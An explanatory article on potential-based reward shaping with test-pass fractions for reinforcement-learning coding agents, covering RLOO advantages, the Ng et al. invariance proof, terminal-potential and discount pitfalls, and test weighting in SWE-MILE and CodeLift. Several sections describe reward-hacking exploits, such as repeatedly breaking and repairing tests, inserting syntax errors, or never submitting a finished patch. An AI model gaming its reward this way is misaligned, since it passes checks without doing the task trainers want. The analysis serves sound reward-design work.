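# Test-pass fractions as potential functions in the training of software-engineering agents

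## How coding agents are rewarded with tests, and what a potential is

A software-engineering agent is a large language model that works on a code repository through tools. It can search, open and edit files and run commands to carry out a written request, most often a bug report. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and an update to the model's weights makes high-reward behaviour more likely and low-reward behaviour less likely.

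A trustworthy reward is hard to find for many skills, but it is easier for software because repositories usually come with tests, small programs that run a piece of the code and report a pass or a fail. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, recommends test execution as the primary reward for fixing repository issues wherever tests exist.

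Most training runs use the tests once, at the end of each attempt. A trainer can also run them during the attempt, score the current state of the repository by the fraction of tests that pass, and reward the agent according to each change in that score. The agent then gains reward as soon as an edit repairs something and loses reward when an edit breaks something. The mathematics behind this idea, called potential-based reward shaping, dates from 1999.

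### One rollout

A rollout is one complete attempt by the agent at a task, from the starting repository to the submitted patch. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes an open training pipeline in which each task pairs an issue description (a bug report or a feature request) with a codebase in its starting state. The tasks come from public collections, including SWE-rebench, which has 6,542 tasks from 1,429 repositories.

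Suppose the issue describes a date parser that rejects 29 February. The agent starts inside a container, an isolated environment with its own file system and terminal. On each turn it writes some reasoning and calls one tool, and the environment returns the result, such as a directory listing, the contents of a file or an error message. The agent uses that result and everything before it to choose its next action. It might search for the parser, open the file, write a short script that reproduces the failure, edit a condition, run the script again, and find that the edit has broken something else. When it has finished, it calls a submit tool. The system then collects all the changes as a patch (a list of the lines added and removed), applies the patch to the original repository and runs the grading tests.

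Song and colleagues allow up to 150 turns and 90 minutes for each training rollout. In the rollouts they collected from two teacher models, most of the solved tasks took between 20 and 60 turns. In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say a rollout typically takes tens or hundreds of actions. Many of these actions only read, while a handful change the code.

### The hidden tests and the binary reward

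The agent may run any tests it finds in the repository and may write its own. Its reward depends on a separate set of tests, which are usually hidden from it. These hidden tests come in two kinds.

A fail-to-pass test (F2P) fails in the starting repository and should pass once the task is done. In the example, an F2P test would feed 29 February 2024 to the parser and check the answer. A pass-to-pass test (P2P) passes in the starting repository and should still pass afterwards; it checks behaviour that the agent was not asked to change. If a P2P test fails after an edit, the edit has caused a regression. P2P tests usually outnumber F2P tests, by one or even two orders of magnitude according to Cui and colleagues.

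The standard reward is 1 if the final patch passes every required test, both F2P and P2P, and 0 otherwise. Song and colleagues use this rule except when a rollout runs out of turns or tokens before the agent submits a patch. In that case, the system submits the patch automatically and gives a reward of 0.5 if it is correct. They added this exception because about a fifth of rollouts early in training ran out of budget and received 0, although 24.3% of those had solved the issue.

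The binary reward measures exactly what the user wants. A patch that fixes the parser but breaks the calendar scores 0, as it should. The problem is how training uses the reward.

### From reward to update

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. For a language model, the policy π assigns a probability to every possible next action, given the history so far. The model's weights determine these probabilities, and training adjusts the weights.

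The raw reward doesn't show how much to adjust the model. A reward of 1 should change the model a lot if it almost never solves the task, and not at all if it always does. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from the reward, which is an estimate of what the model would usually earn on that task. The difference is called the advantage. Training raises the probability of the actions in the rollout if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size.

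One simple baseline comes from running the same task several times. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought into language-model training an estimator named REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others. With k rollouts of one task and rewards R₁ to R_k, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (1/(k − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} Rⱼ

If three rollouts have binary rewards 1, 0 and 0, the successful one has an advantage of 1 − (0 + 0)/2 = 1, and each failed one has 0 − (1 + 0)/2 = −0.5. Leaving a rollout's own reward out of its baseline keeps the estimate unbiased, because the baseline then doesn't depend on that rollout's actions.

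Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the other common method, subtracts the mean reward of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. In practice, these names are used loosely. Song and colleagues call their algorithm GRPO but compute the advantage by leave-one-out, and they omit the division because it would bias the updates according to how much the rewards on a task vary.

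### Eight failures

If the model attempts a hard task eight times and fails every time, all eight rewards are 0, so every baseline and every advantage is also 0. The task therefore contributes nothing to the update, even though the attempts used eight containers and several hundred model calls.

Groups like this are common on hard tasks. If the model solves a task one time in twenty, a group of eight contains no success about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Groups in which every rollout succeeds provide no learning signal either, since each reward equals its baseline. Song and colleagues ran each of their candidate tasks between 3 and 12 times with the teacher models, found that most were either solved nearly always or failed nearly always, and discarded both extremes. This is a reasonable way to save compute, but it also removes the hard tasks on which an agent has the most to learn.

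The eight failures may have differed. One patch may have fixed three of four target behaviours, and another may have broken the module. The obvious remedy is to grade more finely. The pass fraction is the number of passing tests divided by the number of tests counted, and the pass-rate reward is the pass fraction of the final patch, given once at the end of the rollout. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward the natural denser alternative to the binary reward, where "denser" means that more rollouts receive an informative number.

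Suppose the date-parser task has 40 grading tests, 4 of them F2P and 36 P2P. Eight failed rollouts might then look like this (the numbers are invented, and the advantages follow the RLOO formula):

| What the patch did | Rollouts | Tests passing | Binary reward | Advantage (binary) | Pass-rate reward | Advantage (pass-rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 3 F2P tests, broke nothing | 1 | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0.975 | +0.18 |
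| Fixed 2 F2P tests, broke nothing | 1 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0.950 | +0.15 |
| Changed no test result | 4 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 | +0.09 |
| Broke 5 P2P tests | 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0.775 | −0.05 |
| Broke 26 P2P tests | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | −0.65 |

The rewards now rank the eight patches correctly. However, the four patches that achieved nothing score 0.9 and get a positive advantage only because two others broke passing tests. Since 36 of the 40 tests passed from the start, most of the reward comes from not breaking them, and a trainer who wants to change this has to weight the tests differently.

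In practice, the pass-rate reward is denser than a binary one, at least on smaller problems. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on competitive-programming exercises. In 77.5% of the groups where rewards differed at all, the pass-rate reward took three or more distinct values, while a binary reward can take only two. However, the evidence on whether the plain pass fraction produces a better programmer is discouraging.

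### Paying for steps

The pass-rate reward shares a second weakness with the binary reward. Both are given once, at the end of the rollout, and the training algorithm assigns the same advantage to every action in it. As Cui and colleagues point out, a successful rollout may contain pointless exploration and temporary regressions, while a failed one may have found the right file and partly repaired it.

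Rewarding only the final result is defensible for a model that writes a single answer. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that when only the complete text has a true reward, one may as well treat the whole text as a single action. In a repository, however, a trainer can also measure intermediate states by running the tests after any edit, so it seems natural to reward the agent for each edit that improves the results.

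Rewarding progress without penalising its reversal can teach an agent to repeat the same progress. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal, rewarding it for riding towards the goal but not penalising it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal. A coding agent given a bonus whenever a test goes from failing to passing, with no penalty for the reverse, could likewise learn to break and fix the same test repeatedly.

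Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, supplied the cure. They assign to each state s a number Φ(s), the potential of that state. (A state is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next; for a coding agent, above all the contents of the files.) When an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, the agent receives, on top of its ordinary reward, the shaping reward

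F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. An agent that earns rewards R₁, R₂, R₃, … tries to maximise R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …. With γ = 0.99, a reward sixty steps away is multiplied by about 0.55. Language models are commonly trained with γ = 1, which makes the shaping reward the potential after the step minus the potential before it.

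*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, works through the bicycle problem with small numbers. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for each move forward, a move forward gives +2 in total and a move back gives −1. Each round trip then earns 1, so an agent that goes back and forth forever eventually collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal. If potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for successive positions along the road replace the bonus, a move forward still gives +2, but a move back gives −4, so a round trip loses 2, as it did without the bonus. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares the potential to a topography laid over the states. A walker who returns to the starting point has climbed as far as he has descended, so the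 potentials add no net reward to a loop.

Ng and colleagues proved a much stronger result, the invariance guarantee. For any potential, a policy is optimal with the shaping reward if and only if it is optimal without it, provided certain conditions hold, including one on the state in which the episode ends. Under these conditions, a badly chosen potential can slow learning but cannot change which behaviour is best.

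### The pass fraction as a potential

The guarantee leaves the choice of Φ open. For a repository with tests, an obvious choice is to let Φ(s) be the pass fraction of the code in state s. This is a single number that a trainer can compute from the files alone, and it reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when the binary reward would be 1.

In the date-parser task, the starting repository passes 36 of 40 tests, so Φ begins at 0.90. The agent first reads six files. Because reading doesn't change the code and γ = 1, each of these actions earns a shaping reward of 0. The agent's first edit makes two F2P tests pass, which raises Φ to 0.95 and earns +0.05. A refactoring then breaks six tests, so Φ falls to 0.80 and that action alone receives a penalty of 0.15. If the agent undoes the damage, it gets the 0.15 back. Cui and colleagues train agents on a step reward of this type, but their potential scores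 the two kinds of test separately, as the share of F2P tests fixed minus a penalty for P2P tests broken.

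## Turning the pass fraction into a reward for each step

### A rollout with ten tests

Take a task with 10 grading tests, 7 of which pass in the starting repository, so that the potential begins at 0.7. The agent reads some files and then makes three edits. The first edit makes two more tests pass. The second breaks three. The third repairs those three and also fixes the last failing test. With γ = 1, the shaping rewards are:

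| Action | Passing before | Passing after | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| First edit | 7 | 9 | +0.2 |
| Second edit | 9 | 6 | −0.3 |
| Third edit | 6 | 10 | +0.4 |

The rewards sum to 0.3, the difference between the last pass fraction and the first. An agent that went from 7 passing tests to 10 in a single edit would also earn 0.3. The second edit lost 0.3 and the third earned it back, so temporarily breaking the code did not change the total.

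Under a one-sided bonus, say 0.1 for each newly passing test and no penalty for a newly failing one, the same three edits earn 0.2, 0 and 0.4, for a total of 0.6, twice what the single clean edit earns. The agent can also repeatedly put a syntax error into a module that every test imports, so that all ten tests fail, and then delete it. Each repetition earns 1.0, as much as solving the task, and the agent can do this without knowing what the hidden tests check.

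With a potential, the agent loses 1.0 for introducing the syntax error and gains 1.0 for deleting it. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the theory, Bahrpeyma (2026) corrects the common misreading that no step in a loop can earn a positive reward. Single steps can, as the deletion does, but the loop as a whole brings no net gain.

### Why the best policy stays the same

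The general proof uses the same cancellation. Let a rollout pass through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, with one action between each state and the next. The return multiplies the shaping reward for the action taken in s_t by γ^t, so the shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γ^T Φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1) Φ(s_{T−1})]

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

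γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In the ten-test rollout, with γ = 1, the shaping rewards sum to 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) connects this result to physics, where the energy needed to move an object against certain forces, such as gravity, depends only on where the object starts and ends. With γ below 1, the number of steps also matters, because it sets the factor γ^T.

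Now suppose that the final potential Φ(s_T) is 0 for every rollout. The shaping rewards of any rollout then sum to −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose the starting repository, so it can't change this sum. If a policy's expected return from that repository is J without shaping, it is J − Φ(s₀) with shaping. Subtracting the same number from every policy's expected return leaves their order unchanged, which proves the guarantee. The gaps between policies also stay the same, so a policy that falls 0.05 short of the best one without shaping still falls 0.05 short with it. This is why Ng and colleagues could extend the guarantee to near-optimal policies.

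Ng and colleagues' own proof goes state by state, and it shows something more useful for an agent in the middle of a task. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It obeys the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides of that equation, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right, where s′ is the next state. After regrouping, the equation is the Bellman equation of the task with shaping rewards, and its solution is

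Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action in a state loses the same amount of expected return, so the best action stays the best even if the agent reached that state by mistake.

For example, suppose the agent has a patch that passes 9 of 10 tests. It can submit now and receive a binary reward of 0, or it can attempt a rewrite that succeeds with probability 0.3. The values of these choices are 0 and 0.3 without shaping, and −0.9 and −0.6 with it. The rewrite is still better by 0.3, even though a failed attempt might break several tests on the way.

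The proof holds whatever Φ measures and however the environment responds to actions. Ng and colleagues proved that, unless the designer can assume something about the environment, any added reward that lacks the potential form can make a worse policy look best in some environment. Jenner and colleagues later proved that this remains true when the designer has partial knowledge of which transitions are possible, provided the agent could in principle choose between any two states that can follow the current one.

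Other kinds of safe reward exist when the trainer has more information. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, start from an arbitrary bonus and adjust it only where it would change which action is preferable. Finding those places requires continually updated estimates of the ordinary reward each state and action will bring. A trainer of coding agents may not have such estimates, but can get the pass fraction just by running the tests.

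### Faster learning is a separate question

The guarantee does not cover how quickly training finds the best policy. Bahrpeyma stresses that the known guarantees are about safety, and that there is much less theory on when shaping helps.

Forbes and colleagues found that safe shaping didn't help agents learn Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points are so rare that an agent acting at random almost never scores. A common remedy is a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, but this bonus can distract the agent from the real score. They tried three published methods of adding the bonus without changing the best policy. All three made learning worse, and none did better than the plain, unsafe bonus. A game with an exploration bonus is very different from a repository with tests, but the result shows that safe shaping isn't always useful.

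Adding the same constant to every potential can affect learning, even though it should make no difference in the idealised setting, where it shifts every policy's return by the same amount. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant measurably improved learning in agents built on neural networks.

Ng and colleagues observed that the ideal potential Φ(s) is the best return obtainable from s. With a binary reward and γ = 1, that is the probability that the best possible agent, starting from the current files, would end with every test passing. The shaping reward for an edit would then be the change in this probability. The best action in any state would have a value of 0 and every mistake a negative value, so the agent could choose well by looking one step ahead.

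The pass fraction is a rough stand-in for this probability. A half-finished refactoring may fail eight tests out of ten and be one edit away from success, while a patch that passes nine may rest on an approach that can never pass the tenth. Wiewiora proved that, for learners that keep a table of estimated action values, shaping leads to the same updates as setting the table's initial values to the potential. This suggests that shaping acts as a first guess that experience later corrects, and that it speeds up or slows down learning depending on how good the guess is. Bahrpeyma cautions against extending the exact equivalence to neural networks.

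The experiment by Ng and colleagues that most resembles using a pass fraction takes place on a grid, where the agent must collect numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. Their potential estimated the remaining distance from the number of flags already collected, and potentials of this sort reduced learning time substantially. However, a collected flag is never lost and always brings the agent closer to the goal, whereas a passing test can fail again, and getting it to pass may not bring the agent closer to fixing the others.

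The theorem also does not fix a flawed reward. If a wrong patch passes every hidden test, it earns a binary reward of 1, and shaping does not change the rank of a policy that submits it. The potential has the same flaw because it uses the same tests.

### The end of the rollout

The proof assumed a final potential of 0. In the ten-test rollout, however, the files at the end pass all ten tests, so the formula Φ(s) = pass fraction gives the last state a potential of 1.0. The trainer has to decide whether to keep that value or set it to 0.

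Suppose the trainer sets the final potential to 0. The submit action, which changes no files, then earns a shaping reward of 0 − 1.0 = −1.0, plus the binary reward of 1. The shaping rewards for the whole rollout are +0.2, −0.3, +0.4 and −1.0, which sum to −0.7. The sum is the same for any other rollout of this task. For example, a rollout that submits with 9 tests passing gets a total of +0.2 before submitting and −0.9 for submitting, while one that breaks the module so that no tests pass gets a total of −0.7 before submitting and 0 for submitting.

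If the trainer keeps the final potential, the submit action earns no shaping reward and the shaping rewards sum to Φ(end) − 0.7. The table compares the two choices for rollouts with four different endings.

| Tests passing at the end | Binary reward | Shaping sum (final potential 0) | Total | Shaping sum (final potential kept) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | +0.3 | 1.3 |
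| 9 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When a trainer compares rollouts by their total rewards, as the leave-one-out formula does, the effect of shaping depends on the final potential. If it is 0, the constant −0.7 drops out of the comparison and the advantages are exactly those of the binary reward, so eight failures still contribute nothing. Shaping can then change the update only if the training algorithm credits the actions in a rollout separately. If the final potential is kept, the totals do distinguish between the failures, but they equal the binary reward plus the pass-rate reward minus a constant. The trainer could get the same totals by running the tests once, at the end.

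Grześ (2017) explained in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* why the last state needs this special treatment. Ng and colleagues had assumed a single end state that absorbs every episode, so its potential is the same for every policy. The bicycle example with potentials along the road is harmless because it has only one goal. Grześ considered tasks with several possible endings, where the term γ^T Φ(s_T) depends on which one the agent reaches. In his example, one ending gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while another gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second, but with shaping it compares 1000γ with 100 + 10γ and chooses wrongly whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1. Repository tasks also have many endings, because every possible final patch is a different one.

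Grześ had earlier proposed a simpler remedy, setting the shaping reward of the last step to 0, and this paper explains why it fails. The states from which the agent finishes can differ in potential, and those differences still affect the total. For a coding agent, submitting doesn't change the files, so the shaping reward for that step is already 0 if the trainer keeps the final potential. The remedy therefore changes nothing. The trainer has to set the final potential itself to 0, so that the last step's shaping reward subtracts the potential the agent had before submitting.

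The literature now tends to include a condition on the terminal potential. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) defines potential shaping to require a potential of 0 in terminal states. Bahrpeyma states a slightly weaker condition, that the leftover term must not depend on the agent's actions. Any constant would meet it when γ = 1. When γ is below 1, a constant c leaves γ^T c, which depends on the rollout's length T unless c = 0. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, a rollout of 20 actions keeps 0.82 and one of 60 keeps 0.55, so the agent would gain 0.27 by finishing in 20.

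The rule has to cover every way a rollout can stop. Grześ points out that a step limit makes whatever state the agent has reached terminal. Suppose a trainer zeroes the potential when the agent submits but forgets to do so when it runs out of turns. Suppose the trainer also follows Song and colleagues in giving 0.5 for a correct patch that the system submits automatically. An agent with a finished patch then gets 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 in total for submitting it but 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 for wasting its remaining turns, so the best policy is to solve the task and never submit the patch.

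A large loss on the last step has its own drawback. Forbes and colleagues tested a method called potential-based intrinsic motivation, which lets the agent collect bonuses throughout the game and subtracts the whole amount at the end. It was among the methods that did worse than the plain bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. Zeroing a coding agent's final potential is similar, because the agent collects rewards for fixing tests and loses them all when it submits.

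### A safe patch against a risky one

Keeping the final potential can change the best policy, even though partial credit looks harmless. For example, an agent might have two approaches to the ten-test task. The safe patch always passes 9 of the 10 tests. The risky patch passes all 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise passes 5.

The risky patch does better under the binary reward, with an expected reward of 0.1, while the safe patch always gets 0 because it leaves the tenth test failing. But the safe patch has the higher expected pass fraction, at 0.9 compared with 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 for the risky one.

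Let the trainer multiply the potential by a weight α before adding the shaping rewards. With the final potential kept, the expected totals are

safe: α(0.9 − 0.7) = 0.2α

risky: 0.1 + α(0.55 − 0.7) = 0.1 − 0.15α

The safe patch wins when 0.35α is greater than 0.1, that is, when α exceeds about 0.29. With a final potential of 0, both totals contain the same −0.7α:

| α | Safe (kept) | Risky (kept) | Safe (final potential 0) | Risky (final potential 0) |
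|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.07 | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.025 | −0.35 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.70 | −0.60 |

In general, the threshold is the difference between the two patches' probabilities of success divided by the difference between their expected pass fractions, here 0.1/0.35. If the risky patch is only slightly more likely to succeed, a tiny weight is enough to reverse the choice.

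The conflict disappears if some available policy is certain to pass every test, since that policy gets the highest possible score on both rewards. So the trainer may see no harm on easy tasks. The harm arises on tasks where the agent can't be sure of success, which are the tasks that made the trainer want a finer reward.

Some users would rather have the safe patch, so a trainer may reasonably choose to give partial credit for nine working behaviours. But this trains the agent toward a different goal from the one set by the binary reward, and the invariance guarantee no longer applies.

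### When the discount factors disagree

The cancellation also requires the shaping reward to use the same γ as the return that the agent maximises. This is easy to get wrong because "the change in the pass fraction" suggests the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is correct only when γ = 1.

Suppose the trainer uses the plain difference but discounts the return with γ = 0.9. If the agent fixes tests worth 0.2 and breaks them again one step later, it earns 0.2 for the fix and loses 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the break. The net gain is 0.02, or (1 − γ) times the value of the tests. Repeating the cycle forever earns 0.2/(1 + γ), or about 0.105, in total. That is small next to an immediate reward of 1, but a reward of 1 that lies 22 steps away is worth even less, under 0.1 after discounting.

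With the correct formula, the agent gains nothing by fixing tests and then breaking them again. In an example with a discount factor of 0.9, the potential starts at 0.7. The fix raises it to 0.9 and earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.11. The break returns it to 0.7 and earns 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.27, which is discounted to −0.243 because it comes one step later. The sum is −0.133. An agent that spends the same two steps reading files earns 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.07 on each, which also sums to −0.133 after the second reward is discounted.

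Reading a file changes no test result, but with γ below 1, any action that leaves the files alone still receives a small loss of (γ − 1)Φ(s). The cancellation depends on these losses, so a trainer who removes them reintroduces the mismatch. Summed over a whole rollout, the plain difference leaves terms for the first and last states, plus an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s) for each state in between, discounted by its place in the rollout. This extra reward favors staying in states where many tests pass, which gives the agent a reason to put off any refactoring that temporarily breaks tests.

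The opposite mistake gives the agent an incentive to break tests. It occurs when the trainer uses γ = 0.99 in the shaping reward but leaves the return undiscounted, as is common for language models. Each reading step at a potential of 0.9 then receives a reward of −0.009, and 60 such steps receive −0.54. An agent could avoid nearly all of this penalty by breaking every test first, reading while the potential is 0, and repairing the code afterwards. The rewards for these three stages are −0.9, 0 and 0.891, which sum to −0.009. Setting γ = 1 in both places removes this incentive.

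### Conditions to check

A trainer who wants the invariance guarantee to hold for a pass-fraction potential should check the following:

- The binary reward stays in the sum. With a final potential of 0, shaping rewards alone give every policy the same return, so they can't tell a good policy from a bad one.
- The potential depends only on the state of the repository, and the number that ends one step is the number that begins the next. A flaky test breaks this condition if the trainer measures the same files twice and uses both results. Unequal test weights are harmless as long as they stay fixed.
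- The final potential is 0 for every ending, including a turn limit, a token limit and a crash.
- The same γ appears in the shaping reward and in the return.
- Losses count in full. Dropping the negative rewards, or clipping large ones, stops the terms from cancelling and can bring back the profit from breaking and repairing tests.

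## Weighting tests that differ in importance

The pass fraction counts every test equally, although tests differ in how much they check. In the date-parser task, one F2P test might cover the whole reported bug while thirty P2P tests check the names of the months. A trainer can give tests different weights, and the weighted pass fraction is still a potential function. The weights determine how much reward each edit earns, and so what the agent learns first.

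Two training methods, both developed with researchers at Tencent, approach the problem differently. Cui and colleagues published SWE-MILE in September 2026, and Xu and colleagues published CodeLift in October.

SWE-MILE gives each state a potential with two parts. The navigation potential measures how much of the relevant code the agent has seen. The relevant files come from the dataset's annotations or from the reference fix supplied with the task. Each file counts 0.2 once its path appears in a search result and 1 once the agent has seen its contents, and the navigation potential is the average over the files. Reading a file again adds nothing. The verification potential comes from the tests. The overall potential is

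Φ = 0.05 · Φ_navigation + 0.2 · Φ_verification

With two relevant files, an agent that reads both gains 0.05, as much as it gains by repairing one of four F2P tests.

CodeLift replaces the binary reward with a weighted score of the final patch. The weights come from the test results of patches the model has just written for the same task, so they change as the model improves. CodeLift also scores some intermediate states with the same weights and uses those scores to adjust the credit for different parts of a rollout.

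### What equal weights get wrong

Xu and colleagues find three imbalances in the plain pass fraction. The first, which they call multiplicity imbalance, occurs when a suite contains many tests for one behaviour and a single test for another. Programmers often write one test function and run it on a list of inputs, and the test runner counts each input as a separate test. In R2E-Gym, the collection of repository tasks on which they trained, 43.0% of the tests belong to families generated this way. A few families are very large and most are small. Other tests may overlap in the same way without being labelled as related.

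Progress-regression imbalance is the problem seen earlier in the date-parser task, where most of the pass fraction came from P2P tests. Difficulty imbalance arises because easy tests outnumber hard ones. Most tests in R2E-Gym pass on nearly every patch the model writes, so a patch can score highly while failing every hard test.

To measure the effect, Xu and colleagues rescored the final patches from CodeLift's training run by the raw pass fraction. They counted a family of tests as passing only if all its tests passed, and compared patches that gained passing families with patches that lost them. Under the raw pass fraction, the mean penalty for a regression was 3.71 times the mean reward for progress. With CodeLift's weights, the ratio was 1.08.

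If an edit brings either the average gain or the average loss, it must succeed at least 79% of the time to be worth making with a ratio of 3.71 (3.71/4.71), compared with 52% for a ratio of 1.08. An agent trained on the raw pass fraction therefore has a reason to leave the code alone.

The advantages follow the same pattern. Around step 50 of the run that used the raw pass rate, 58.3% of positive advantage went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged, like the four patches in the date-parser example that achieved nothing. At the same stage of CodeLift's run, 81.6% of positive advantage went to patches that made progress.

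The 58.3% figure can't show that caution caused the collapse, because the raw pass-rate run was failing by then and a collapsing model may produce many patches that change nothing for other reasons. Its benchmark score had stayed below the untrained model's for so long that Xu and colleagues stopped the run. The ratio of 3.71 is better evidence about the reward itself, since it compares two scoring rules on the same patches.

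One of their cases, from the data-analysis library pandas, shows how equal weights can rank two patches in the wrong order. The patch should make three internal classes produce a deprecation warning when accessed and remove them from the list of names that the module exposes, without breaking an existing function that builds blocks of data. Nine tests grade the patch: three check the warning, one for each class; one checks the list of names; one checks block construction; and the other four pass on every patch the model wrote.

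Patch A adds the warnings but leaves the list of names wrong and breaks block construction. Patch B corrects the list and keeps block construction working but adds no warnings. Patch A has the higher pass fraction, 7/9 (0.778) against 6/9 (0.667), although it gets only one of the three behaviours right and patch B gets two. CodeLift's weights reverse the order, giving patch A 0.375 and patch B 0.625.

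### Scoring repairs and regressions separately

The idea of giving repaired tests extra weight is older than language-model agents. GenProg, a program-repair system that Westley Weimer, Claire Le Goues and colleagues introduced in 2009, evolved a population of edited programs, scored each one by a weighted count of the tests it passed, and kept the better ones. In the developers' experiments, a test that exposed the bug counted ten times as much as a test that the original program already passed.

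In a task with 4 F2P and 200 P2P tests, an edit that repairs one F2P test and breaks one P2P test leaves the equally weighted pass fraction at 200/204. With GenProg's weights of 10 per F2P test and 1 per P2P test, the maximum score is 240, and the same edit raises the score by 9, or 0.0375 of the maximum.

A different approach computes one pass rate for each kind of test. Let f be the share of F2P tests that pass and p the share of P2P tests that pass. Xu and colleagues tested the harmonic mean of the two as a rival to CodeLift:

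H = 2fp / (f + p)

with H = 0 when both rates are zero. The harmonic mean is low whenever either rate is low, so an agent that changes nothing no longer scores 0.98. It scores 0, because f = 0.

SWE-MILE's verification potential also starts at 0 and reaches 1 when every test passes, but it subtracts regressions explicitly. If f is the share of F2P tests repaired and b the share of P2P tests broken,

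Φ_verification = f − 0.1 · [b > 0] − 0.5 · b

The bracket equals 1 if any P2P test is broken and 0 otherwise. Cui and colleagues included this flat penalty because a single regression would otherwise be penalized very little when there are many P2P tests. On the task with 4 F2P and 200 P2P tests, an edit that fixes one F2P test and breaks one P2P test earns 0.25 − 0.1 − 0.5/200 = +0.1475.

The table compares the three rules on this task.

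| State of the repository | Pass fraction | Harmonic mean | SWE-MILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9804 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 repaired | 0.9853 | 0.4000 | 0.2500 |
| 1 repaired, 1 broken | 0.9804 | 0.3996 | 0.1475 |
| 1 repaired, 2 broken | 0.9755 | 0.3992 | 0.1450 |
| 1 broken | 0.9755 | 0 | −0.1025 |
| 3 repaired, 200 broken | 0.0147 | 0 | 0.1500 |
| 4 repaired | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As a potential, the harmonic mean H does not respond to broken P2P tests at the start of a rollout, because f is 0, and so is H, until the first F2P test passes. An agent could break fifty P2P tests while preparing its first repair without any of those edits lowering H. Even after the first repair, breaking one P2P test lowers H by only 0.0004.

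SWE-MILE's formula subtracts 0.1025 for the first broken test but only 0.0025 for each one after that. An agent that has broken one test therefore loses little for each further test it breaks, and gains little from each repair until the last. With twenty broken tests, the first nineteen repairs add a total of 0.0475 and the last adds 0.1025. In the extreme case, a patch that repairs three F2P tests and breaks all 200 P2P tests has a potential of 0.15, which is higher than that of the untouched repository.

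Whether a repair outweighs a regression also depends on how many F2P tests the task has. With 4, one repair adds 0.25 to the reward, which more than offsets one regression. With 10 or more, a repair adds at most 0.1 while a regression subtracts more than 0.1, so an edit that does one of each loses reward. The number of F2P tests often reflects how finely a developer divided the checks, and has little to do with how serious the regression is. Splitting one F2P test into ten would make the agent more cautious about the same bug.

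SWE-MILE uses a different rule when the task is to write a whole repository from a specification. Such a task usually starts from an empty directory and may have hundreds or thousands of tests. With 1,000 tests, passing one more raises the pass fraction by only 0.001. Cui and colleagues therefore use the number of passing tests minus the number that passed at the start, with no division. To stop one large edit from dominating the update, they cap each step's change at a gain of 3 tests or a loss of 6, then multiply it by 0.1.

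These limits break the cancellation on which the guarantee depends. Suppose an agent deletes four functions in one edit and 12 tests fail. The rule counts only 6 of the lost tests, so the reward for the edit is −0.6. If the agent then restores the functions one at a time and three tests recover with each, it receives 0.3 four times, or 1.2. It ends with the same code and a net reward of 0.6. Cui and colleagues argue that rewarding differences in potential naturally prevents this kind of exploit. That is true of the unclipped rule, but under the clipped rule it holds only for cycles in which the agent breaks and repairs tests in steps of similar size. They measure consecutive edits to the same files together, which makes the exploit harder, but an agent could alternate between files.

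Cui and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limitation that the verification potential does not account for each test's importance to the task, so two states can have the same value even though one represents much more progress. Because their formula counts tests within each kind, it corrects progress-regression imbalance but not multiplicity imbalance.

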